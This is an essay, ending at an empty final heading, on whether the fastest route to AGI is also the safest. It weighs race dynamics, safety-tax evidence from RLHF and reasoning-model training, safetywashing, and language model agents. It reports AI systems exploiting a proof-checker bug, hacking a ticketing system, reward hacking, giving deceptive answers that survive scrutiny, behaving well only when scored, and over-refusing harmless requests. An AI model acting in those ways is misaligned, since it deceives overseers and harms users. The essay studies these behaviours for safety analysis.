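# Is the Fastest Route to AGI Also the Safest? The Strategic Convergence Thesis

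## What does it mean for the fastest and safest routes to AGI to coincide?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of them have warned in public that it could bring about a catastrophe. One might expect such a company to face a choice between getting there quickly and getting there safely. The convergence thesis denies that there is such a choice: it holds that the fastest route to AGI is also the safest one. (The name has nothing to do with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as money or computing power.)

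A route to AGI here includes the kind of system being built, who builds it, how fast they work and how they release the results. Two firms that build the same system on different schedules are on different routes.

### The terms

The definition of AGI above follows *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's approach. Other definitions are more demanding. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind that statement, plans for a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. The choice of definition matters because a method that quickly reaches the level of an average office worker may stall before it reaches the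 level of an expert, in which case the fastest route to one kind of AGI is not the fastest route to the other.

Capability is what an AI system can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. Alignment is the work of making the system pursue what its developers or users intend. In an example from Dragan and colleagues, a user asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and the system breaks into the ticketing software to get seats that other people already hold. The system is capable but misaligned, and making it more capable without changing its inclinations would make the problem worse.

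Safety covers more than alignment. Shah and colleagues group the dangers under misuse (a user directs the system to do harm), misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend), mistakes, and structural risks, which arise between many people, firms and AI systems without any single one being at fault. Their example of a mistake is a system running a power grid that burns out a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Better capability is one of the remedies they list for mistakes, which makes mistakes the easiest case for the convergence thesis, but also the least important one. They judge severe harm from mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of the paper's scope.

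Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its speed is a separate question from when it starts, and OpenAI thinks a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. Speed can be measured relative to the inputs to capability (computing power, research effort) or in calendar time. Shah and colleagues assume that capability will not jump unless those inputs do too, but they find it plausible that AI systems doing research would shorten the whole process in calendar time. A takeoff could therefore be smooth relative to its inputs and still leave people very little time to react.

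The safety tax is the extra cost or delay of building a system safely. Papers on training methods often call it the alignment tax. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects for researchers, disputes the assumption that this tax always exists and points to past and present research that advanced safety and capability together. In such cases the tax is negative because the safer method also works better.

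The convergence thesis requires more than a negative tax on one method. Suppose that a new training technique saves three months and lowers the risk, while a long round of testing adds six months and lowers the risk further. A developer in a hurry will adopt the technique and skip the testing. The fastest route includes measures that save time, regardless of their effect on safety, and omits those that add time. It is therefore also the safest route only if none of the omitted measures would lower the risk.

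### Four claims under one name

People who say that speed and safety go together may mean any of four things:

1. Safety research and capability research are the same work.
2. The kind of AI that developers can build soonest is the easiest to make safe.
3. Arriving sooner lowers the risk.
4. A careful developer should be first.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, comes close to the same-work view in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), where he counts safety and alignment among the capabilities of AI. He does not infer that safety will improve automatically. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he judged that more capable models had also become more aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if a model's rate of serious failure halves while the harm from each failure triples, expected harm rises by half. OpenAI calls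 the split between safety and capability a "false dichotomy" but, two sentences later, asks for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise. That ratio can change only if the two are partly separate.

The claim about kinds of AI is that one design is both the fastest and the safest route to AGI, regardless of when it is built or who builds it. *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (Kaplan, 2024) makes this claim for a network of many AI agents and people, which is the design of Kaplan's own company. Others make the same claim for quite different systems, so they cannot all be right.

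Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner is safer, provided that the takeoff is then slow. This claim is about when AGI arrives, and it could be true even if every safety measure slowed development. It also applies only to the early part of the route, because OpenAI expects that developers may later have to slow down together at critical junctures.

Askell and Carlsmith describe Anthropic's existence as "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. They write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that powerful AI is coming anyway.

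Some of these claims could be true and others false, and two of them are in tension. If safety research and capability research were the same, a reckless developer could not reach AGI without doing all the safety work, and it would hardly matter who got there first. Anyone who wants the careful developer to win must therefore think that a careless one could win. Anthropic's bet therefore presupposes that, for at least one developer, the fastest route to AGI is not the safest.

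### Identical, correlated or compatible

Each claim also comes in different strengths. A route r takes t(r) years and has a chance p(r) of ending in catastrophe.

On the strictest reading, a single route is both the fastest and the safest. Kaplan makes this claim about his own design, which he calls the fastest, safest and most profitable path to superintelligence (AI that outperforms people on any cognitive task, a higher bar than AGI). A developer who believed this could choose a route by speed alone.

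On a looser reading, the faster routes to AGI among those available are usually also safer, so a route's speed supports a first guess about its safety. OpenAI's statement that safety and capabilities are "correlated in many ways" fits this reading.

Speed and safety may also be merely compatible, meaning that some route is fast enough and safe enough, even if it is neither the fastest nor the safest. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, plans to advance capability as fast as possible while its safety work stays ahead. In the notation above, that means choosing the route with the lowest t(r) among those whose p(r) is below some limit. The limit changes the choice only if the fastest route exceeds it, so a company that thinks it needs one is at least allowing that speed and safety may diverge. Even if the two are compatible, a developer would still need to check whether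 a particular fast route is safe enough.

These are easy to confuse. iQ's *AGI & AI Presentations*, a page of talks from Kaplan's company, reports his view that the fastest path to AGI could be the safest "if appropriately designed". This sounds like identity but depends mostly on the condition, since many paths could be safe if somebody designed them appropriately.

### Two routes and a rival

Even if we know t and p exactly, which route is safest can depend on what other people do. Suppose a developer can take Route A, which takes 5 years and carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, or Route B, which takes 8 years and carries a 5% risk. A developer who cares about safety and has no competitors should take B.

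Now suppose a reckless rival will finish in 6 years with a 40% risk, and that only the first AGI built adds any risk. If the developer takes route A, it finishes a year before the rival and the risk is 20%, but if it takes B, the rival finishes first and the risk is 40%. The rival makes A the developer's safest choice, even though neither route has changed.

| Developer's choice | Rival goes ahead | Rival waits as well |
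|---|---|---|
| Route A (5 years) | 20% | 20% |
| Route B (8 years) | 40% | 5% |

The developer's reasoning leaves out the right-hand column. If both sides waited, the risk would be 5%, and everyone, including the rival, would be better off than in any other cell. The meaning of "safest" therefore depends on which options are treated as fixed. A is the safest choice if the rival's plans are fixed, but if the two sides can reach an agreement, it is safest for one to choose B and the other to wait. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the fastest route is the safest, because only one of them thinks the rival can be persuaded.

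The case for A also depends on how fast and how risky the rival is. Let q be the chance that the rival finishes in 6 years, and suppose that otherwise it does not finish before year 8. Route B then carries a risk of 0.40q + 0.05(1 − q), which is below A's 20% as long as q is under 3/7, or about 43%. A developer who thinks q is lower than that should stay with B. B is also the better choice if the rival's risk is only 15%, because the rival is then safer than the developer's own hurried effort.

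The assumption that the first arrival settles everything matters even more. Suppose instead that each system poses a separate risk, regardless of which arrives first. Taking A then means running the 20% risk in year 5 and, if all goes well, the rival's 40% risk in year 6, for a total of 52%. Taking B means running the rival's 40% risk in year 6 and then a 5% risk in year 8, for a total of 43%, so the faster route is more dangerous. The argument for speed therefore holds only if the early, careful winner uses its victory to remove the danger from the rival. Formal models of races also let each side's pace respond to the other's.

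Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides a real example. The version that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and these two lists correspond closely to the two columns of the table. The company commits to following the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

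GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the February 2026 revision that introduced this change, reports the company's second justification for it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This kind of incentive matters in the example because the developer choosing between A and B is usually the one estimating both the 20% and the 40%.

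### Why a single winner would be surprising

Even setting rivals aside, there is reason to doubt that the fastest route is also the safest, because it would be surprising if the best option for one goal were also the best for a different one. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), made this general argument in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). His essay opens with Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, and Oliver answers that donating to the opera happens to be best for that too.

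Oliver may be right, but it would be surprisingly lucky if the fastest route to AGI were also the safest. Suppose there are n routes, and how they rank on speed is unrelated to how they rank on safety. Each route, including the fastest, is then equally likely to be the safest, so the chance that the same route is both is 1/n. That is one in five for five routes and one in twenty for twenty.

Speed and safety may well be related, as Lewis thinks most pairs of measures worth comparing are. A positive relationship raises the chance that one route is both fastest and safest, but by less than one might expect. If each of two routes has its speed and safety scores drawn, independently of the other route's, from a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is one half when ρ is 0, two thirds when ρ is 0.5, and about 86% when ρ is 0.9. Adding routes lowers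 the chance, and for any correlation short of perfect it approaches zero as the number of routes grows, although slowly if the correlation is high.

Five invented routes make the point without the formula:

| Route | Years to AGI | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 15% |
| Q | 5 | 10% |
| R | 6 | 20% |
| S | 8 | 25% |
| T | 10 | 30% |

Slower routes are mostly riskier here, with a correlation of 0.92 between years to AGI and risk. But P, the fastest route, carries 50% more risk than Q, the safest, and is only a year faster. Choosing P is still safer than choosing a route at random, which would carry an average risk of 20%.

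Lewis gives two reasons why the top performer on one measure may not be the top performer on a related one. The first is chance. If safety depends on anything besides speed, one of the many routes nearly as fast as the fastest will probably do better on those other things. The second is that people at the top of a field specialise. In the general population, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Similarly, a developer who has already made every improvement that helps both speed and safety can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other.

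He also says a double winner is less surprising when there are few options, when the correlation is very strong, or when the scores have heavy tails, so that one option can be far ahead of the rest. Defenders of the convergence thesis could appeal to the first condition, since a coincidence would be unremarkable if the only routes to AGI were to continue with today's language models or to start afresh. But a route also includes a pace and a manner of release, which can vary by small steps. The fastest route therefore has a slightly slower alternative, in which the same developer tests the same system for six more months. For the fastest route to be the safest, those six months must bring no net gain in safety. A fact about the design could show this only if the design left nothing for testing to find. Otherwise the argument needs a fact about timing, such as a rival who would reach AGI in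 the meantime, so the claims about designs depend on claims about dates and developers.

Lewis's title describes convergence as "suspicious" as well as "surprising" because it may reflect bias. His warning sign is a person who already holds a commitment, meets a new consideration, and finds after some ingenious argument that it supports the commitment. Several defenders of the convergence thesis fit this description. OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models as a business, and Kaplan's paper advertises more than 1,800 pages of patent-pending designs. As Lewis says, this does not make them wrong, and people inside a field sometimes know things that outsiders do not. But their arguments deserve less weight, and the thesis would have stronger support if someone with no stake in speed looked directly for the safest route and found that it was also the fastest.

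Weaker claims are much less suspect. Lewis would doubt that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste, but he would not object to the claim that it is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and worse on taste. Likewise, it would take no great coincidence for the fastest route to AGI to be among the safer ones.

A reader's comment under the essay cites a related principle from economics, the Tinbergen rule, under which a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent policy targets to meet them all. For an AI developer, the choice of route is one instrument. Barak in effect proposes another when he asks developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times. With both instruments, a developer could choose a route largely for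 its speed and still act on its risk, although computing power spent on monitoring can't be used to build the next model.

### When a coincidence has a cause

Lewis's argument is strongest when there is no known link between the two rankings. If they share a common cause, we may expect the same option to come first in both. For example, it isn't surprising when the same runner wins the 100 and 200 metres, because both races depend on sprinting ability.

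If the two routes coincide, the most plausible reason is that uncontrollable systems are useless. A firm that builds an AI agent nobody can steer will struggle to sell it and cannot rely on it to help build the next one, so an approach that produces such agents is slow because it is unsafe. Barak accepts a version of this, writing that as models become more agentic (able to act over many steps on a user's behalf), "safety will become critical for utility". Kaplan adds an old lesson of software engineering, that it costs less to design quality into a program than to test it in afterwards. By that reasoning, attending to safety early would save time.

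A footnote in Lewis's own essay describes a similar mechanism. Moral theories with very different foundations mostly agree that stealing and lying are bad. He suggests that this is because people judge the theories partly by common sense and drop those that repeatedly conflict with it. Buyers could weed out uncontrollable AI in much the same way.

However, weeding out the worst options is a poor way to find the best. If buyers refuse any route with a risk above 20%, S and T drop out of the table, but the fastest remaining route is still not the safest. The correlation between years and risk also falls, from 0.92 across all five routes to 0.5 across the remaining three, so speed is a weaker guide to safety than it was before.

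The common cause also works only on failures that buyers notice and don't want to pay for. The person who asked for cinema tickets, for example, got the seats. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though it has the knowledge that they are wrong. Customers would see an excellent product. Buyers also need time to learn. Barak compares AI with commercial aviation, where everyone has a very strong interest in safety and about one flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident. Cutting deaths per passenger kilometre roughly a hundredfold took fifty years, and he does not expect AI developers to have that long.

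So the reply to Lewis works for common, visible failures, where an unsafe system is also a bad product. It would apply to rare and severe failures only if the work that makes a system useful also removed dangers that no customer has complained about yet.

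## Does work on safety also make AI more capable?

Whether useful work also removes hidden dangers depends on how much safety research and capability research overlap. The case for a large overlap starts from the point that an uncontrollable system is of little use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) says that alignment difficulties may hold back capability for this reason, "at least to some degree", but the rest of the report assumes that someone will solve alignment well enough.

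### Tasks too hard for people to judge

Boaz Barak gives a more specific reason. Developers train a model by scoring what it does, which is very hard when the task is too difficult for people to judge. He thinks they will have to solve this problem to build superhuman or self-improving AI. Following instructions in a setting too complex for people to oversee, and reporting honestly on what happened there, are tasks of the same kind. A method for training superhuman skill should therefore work for training obedience and honesty too. If nobody finds such a method, AI will stay less capable and so less dangerous.

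Genewein and colleagues describe a similar obstacle, which they call the Evaluation Problem. AI can improve quickly only if something scores its work quickly and accurately, including work beyond human level. Otherwise progress may stall, or the system may get better at exploiting faults in the scoring. They recount an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. A developer who counted solved conjectures would have seen the total rise without getting the proofs. Fixing the bug would have helped both to keep the agents honest and to produce real proofs.

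The argument has three gaps. In some fields, a program can check work that few people could judge. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many in the proof-checking language Lean. Training against a proof checker can produce superhuman mathematics, but it doesn't teach a model to report honestly on anything else. AI research may be partly checkable in the same way, because a better training method produces a better score, so self-improvement could begin before anyone has solved the general problem.

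A model may also become superhuman at tasks that nobody scored accurately, because skills learned on easier tasks can carry over to harder ones, and flawed feedback can teach real skill along with some cheating. A method of training for honesty also doesn't guarantee an honest model. Developers would still have to use it, and this sort of training mostly improves average behaviour in the situations they score. Barak's argument gives a good reason to expect better tools for supervision, but a developer in a hurry might not use them for anything beyond the next product.

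### Early results from human feedback

The best-known evidence for a negative safety tax is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

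People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come from the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

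These are large gains in usefulness, but it is less clear how much they added to capability. The small model did not contain more knowledge than the large one. GPT-3 could already do many of the same tasks if the user worded the request carefully, and when the prompt included worked examples, people preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, down from 85%. Much of RLHF's effect was therefore on how the model tended to respond rather than on what it was capable of. That is still very valuable to a company selling the model, and the revenue may speed up AGI, but this route is less direct than the headline comparison suggests.

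The first version of the method also made the model worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in removed most of the loss. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too. When a user asked it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size, so training it to follow instructions made one kind of misuse easier.

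Researchers at Anthropic had a broader aim, which included getting models to refuse harmful requests. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest alignment measures helped more as models grew and did not harm the performance of large ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested RLHF on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse on a range of language tests. The 13-billion and 52-billion models did better than before when the prompt contained no examples, and about as well as before when it contained some. RLHF also made models better at programming if they had already had extra training on code.

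So the same method made small models less capable and large ones more capable, and a researcher with access only to small models would have drawn the wrong conclusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as something safety training will "inevitably" impose. The survey cites work in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, but Anthropic's results show that such losses aren't inevitable.

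Even in the large models, training for harmlessness conflicted with training for helpfulness. People judging only helpfulness preferred models Anthropic had trained only to be helpful over models it had also trained to be harmless. A reward model trained on one of these aims did much worse than chance at judging the other. The conflict shrank in larger models, at least among the reward models, but Bai and colleagues still expected caution to reduce performance somewhat. Customers want a model to follow their instructions, so training it to do so improves the product. Training it to refuse doesn't improve the product in the same way, because the person making the request wanted an answer.

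### Rewarding the steps or the answer

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported another kind of negative tax in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). One model wrote many solutions to each math problem, and a second model, the verifier, estimated which were correct. Under outcome supervision, the verifier learned from the final answers alone, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct. Under process supervision, people marked every step and the verifier learned to predict their marks.

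Lightman and colleagues considered process supervision safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. Rewarding outcomes can teach a model to get the right result by means nobody intended. Process supervision also worked better, by about 8% according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), but labeling the steps took people a lot of work. The researchers said they did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

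Two years later, a major advance in reasoning came from rewarding outcomes. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers fixed rules could check, for instance by running a program. The developers had tried rewarding individual steps and given up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study that reconstructs how research projects developed, lists their reasons. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning or tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Using a learned model to score the steps also led to reward hacking, in which the model in training finds ways to score well without doing the task well, and the scoring model needed repeated retraining.

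This does not refute the earlier result, because Lightman and colleagues used their verifier to choose among finished solutions, whereas DeepSeek used rewards to train the model itself. Long training against a learned reward gives a model many more chances to find flaws in that reward, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the problem grows as training goes on. But the episode shows that a negative tax in one setting can disappear in another. If process supervision had been both safer and faster for training reasoning models, DeepSeek would have had good reason to keep it.

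It also bears on Barak's argument. A reward that the model could exploit did get in the way of capability, as he would expect. DeepSeek's response, though, was to concentrate on problems with checkable answers, which let it make rapid progress without learning to supervise harder ones. It left most of the training on human preferences until last. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with a later account of R1, explains that the developers introduced learned preference rewards only in the final stage, once the model could already reason well. (The model still writes out reasoning that people can read, which is a separate possible advantage for safety.)

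### What safety training costs reasoning models

Adding safety training last made it possible to measure how much capability the model lost. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, which others had already trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests with suitable responses. One set of responses contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other, from the SafeChain dataset, contained long reasoning before the answer. They then tested the model on 1,000 new harmful questions, competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and graduate-level science.

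| Model | Harmful answers | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B plus short refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B plus SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Training the model to reason had more than tripled its rate of harmful answers. Training it on short refusals nearly eliminated them, but left it worse at reasoning than it was before the reasoning training. SafeChain harmed reasoning much less, but also reduced harmful answers much less. The pattern was similar in two other reasoning models, though SafeChain made one of them, LIMO, worse on both measures. LIMO's science score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

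The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors. A developer working to a deadline would care far more about losing half the model's reasoning accuracy than about the delay. The method was also crude. It used short refusals that contained the same brief thought, which may have taught the model to stop reasoning. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety examples written more like a model's own output would do less damage.

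Later methods have reduced the tax a great deal. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including one that leaves the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead alter the direction of the training itself. At each step, suppose that safety training would move the model's parameters in direction s and reasoning training would move them in direction r. For a small step of size η in direction s, reasoning performance changes by roughly η(s·r), where s·r is positive if the two directions broadly agree and negative if they conflict. When they conflict, the method replaces s with

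s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) r,

which removes the part of the safety update that opposes reasoning and keeps the rest. If r is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 1), for example, then s′ is (0, 1). The model still moves towards safety, but no longer moves backwards on reasoning. The guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps, and only for the kinds of reasoning problem in the training data.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the safety average rose from 65.8 to 94.3 and the general-ability average rose from 73.4 to 73.8. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, the share of harmful requests for which the model's reasoning passed a safety test rose from 38% to 73%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,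 fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

These results rule out a large, unavoidable loss of reasoning ability, but they are weaker evidence that there is no loss at all. The 14-billion-parameter model's small gain in its average score across five tests is less than it would get from one more correct answer on one of them, a 30-question mathematics competition. The 7-billion-parameter model fell six points on one coding test, which small gains on other tests partly offset. Most of that fall came in a short preparatory stage, before the corrected updates began. Sun and colleagues also trained their models on mathematics and code alongside the safety data, but compared them with originals that had received no such extra training. A developer with a fixed budget would want a comparison with a model whose entire budget had gone to reasoning.

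A separate test found a larger drawback. The 7-billion-parameter model with these high safety scores refused 48% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 5% for the original model. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%, with a small loss of safety. Customers care about needless refusals, but mathematics tests don't measure them.

All these measurements concern one part of safety, how a model handles harmful requests. They don't show what developers would have to give up to make sure a model isn't deceiving them, or whether this is possible at all.

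### When a safety score measures capability

Another way to look for overlap is to check whether more capable models are also safer. Richard Ren and colleagues did this with dozens of chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely that score correlated with the model's results on various safety benchmarks.

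Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. These benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which has questions about common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests whether a model can predict ordinary moral judgements. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) did not rise with capability in the same way, and neither did resistance to agreeing with users to flatter them. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models generally gave more correct answers, which counts as less safe.

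Supporters of the convergence thesis can read the high correlations as good news. If more capable models are also more truthful, developers get some safety without working on it separately, and slowing capability research delays that benefit. This reading is fair when the benchmark measures something that matters in itself. For example, a doctor who uses AI to check a dosage is safer with a model that knows more medicine.

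Ren and colleagues are more sceptical. When scores on a safety benchmark track capability very closely, the benchmark may be little more than another test of capability. A company can then present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. A model needs knowledge to do well on TruthfulQA, but a knowledgeable model can still lie, and a model that predicts moral judgements correctly need not act on them. The researchers want to isolate progress that improves safety more than it improves everything else. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, because a test that measures nothing would also have one.

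The correlations also can't show whether safety work produces capability. They compare finished models, and larger models trained on more data may do better on both kinds of test without any safety research. Better evidence that the same work improves both would be a safety project that made later models more capable, as InstructGPT made GPT-3 more useful. Developers also have to make a separate effort to improve on the safety benchmarks that don't track capability.

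*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should make that effort at a matching pace. On a graph of capability against safety, AI should stay near a 45-degree line, with both improving at the same rate. Systems that are far more capable than they are safe would cross "red lines" such as helping to make weapons or deceiving people, and earlier "yellow lines" would trigger stricter testing. Despite the name, this is a recommendation. According to the paper, safety is lagging far behind, which could not happen if safety and capability work were the same. The graph also needs a common scale that defines how much safety equals one unit of capability. Without one, redrawing an axis changes the angle of the line, so the useful part of the proposal is the set of warning thresholds.

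### When a useful safety method speeds up AI

A negative tax can also increase risk. A method that makes a model safer and easier to sell attracts investment, which may bring more dangerous systems sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. Suppose a technique lowers the risk from AGI by two percentage points but makes AGI arrive a year sooner, and another year of safety research would have lowered the risk by three points. The technique then raises the risk by one point overall, even though it makes every model that uses it safer.

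Critics have made this objection to RLHF, which people worried about AI risk helped to develop and which then became a standard part of commercial chatbots. Paul Christiano, an early developer of the method who worked on InstructGPT, replied in 2023 that he thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI. Simpler methods, such as imitating good examples, worked nearly as well at the time, he argued, and companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated what the models could do and progress was more sudden once somebody found out. Finally, he argued that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study the harder problems it leaves unsolved.

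Christiano's last point is the most convincing. Reward hacking became a practical research subject because people trained models against learned rewards and saw what went wrong. His claim that RLHF barely accelerated AI is harder to judge, since it depends on what companies would have done without the early research. The more confident we are in that claim, the less we can use RLHF to support the convergence thesis as an example of safety work that put developers on a faster route. This doesn't affect Christiano's defence, which requires only that the research was worth doing.

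### Failures that customers don't see

Ouyang and colleagues remarked that developers might not adopt an alignment method with a high "alignment tax", such as a large loss of performance on other tasks. Developers will readily adopt a method that fixes faults customers notice, such as invented sources or refusals of harmless questions. For this kind of work, the view that safety work and capability work are the same is largely right.

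Rare failures are harder to detect. A fault that causes serious harm once in a million requests has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 requests, the number that Huang and colleagues used. A customer who makes 1,000 requests a year has the same chance of encountering it that year, so about 999 in 1,000 such customers would have no reason to complain. Yet if the company's customers make 100 million requests, the fault will cause about 100 serious failures. Making the model more reliable on common tasks might happen to remove the fault, but ordinary use gives the company little information about whether it has.

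More testing helps with rare failures if the test requests resemble real ones. It may not help with a model that behaves well only when people are scoring its answers, because the model would behave well on the additional tests too. In 2022, Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied average behaviour, not the worst case, and worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface". Later measurements of the safety tax are also mostly based on answers to test questions.

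Even a known weakness can persist if it rarely causes visible trouble. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* gives Barak's example of MD5, an algorithm that many computer systems relied on for security. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it as late as 2020. Replacing it would have made those systems safer, but their users would not have seen any difference. An AI developer in a hurry has a similar incentive. It will work to stop its model from inventing sources because customers complain about them, but it has much less reason to spend six months looking for a fault that one customer in a thousand will encounter.

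## Are language models both the quickest route and the easiest to make safe?

Hidden faults would matter less if the quickest kind of AI to build also came with a good understanding of what people want. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, thought AI had developed in this direction (Leike, 2022). An agent trained from scratch on games learns to get a high score but learns very little about human values. Its developers would have to teach it about people before they could explain what they wanted from it. A language model picks up much of this knowledge from its training text. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leike pointed out that language models understand ordinary language and "know so much about humans".

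If he is right, the same text makes a model both more capable and easier to align, so it would not be surprising if speed and safety went together. Language models have also been the quickest route so far, since all the leading developers now build their general-purpose systems on them. But what a model learns from text only makes it easier to explain a goal to the model, and doesn't make the model pursue that goal.

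### Goals and plans in plain language

On its own, a language model only produces text. A language model agent adds a program that repeatedly calls the model and acts on what it writes. In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described agents that keep their goals, beliefs, observations and plans as ordinary sentences in a file. The program sends the model a description of what is happening, and the model summarises it. The program saves the summary, asks the model for a plan that fits the stored goals and beliefs, carries out the next step and starts again.

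Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town inhabited by agents running on GPT-3.5. Each agent began with a written backstory and added its experiences to a list of memories. The model scored the memories for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day, which it could revise as things happened. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, started the day planning to run in a local election, and by evening the town was discussing his chances. His memories and plans were stored in a file, where anyone could read why he had spent the day canvassing.

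Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this design eases several old problems in alignment. The first is misspecified reward, a score that doesn't quite capture what the developer wants and so can lead to reward hacking. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that earned points for hitting targets circled a lagoon and hit the same ones repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A developer can tell a language model agent to stack the bricks or to try to win the race, and the model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

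An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score if two things went together in training. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When the researchers moved it to a setting with few chests and many keys, it collected keys for their own sake. Another agent, trained to find a yellow diagonal line, tended to choose yellow gems over red diagonal lines, though nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape mattered. With a language model agent, the developer can say which one matters.

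Neural networks are also hard to interpret, and the two philosophers accepted that the network inside a language model agent is as opaque as any other. But the neurons in a person's head are opaque too, and people still predict each other's behaviour fairly well from beliefs and desires. A language model agent's beliefs and desires are written in the file, where people can read them.

They also expected the design to succeed commercially, because it can plan better than a language model alone, it takes instructions in plain English, and customers and governments prefer systems they can understand. If so, developers in a hurry would choose the safer kind of AI without having to be persuaded.

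### A tenfold cut in risk?

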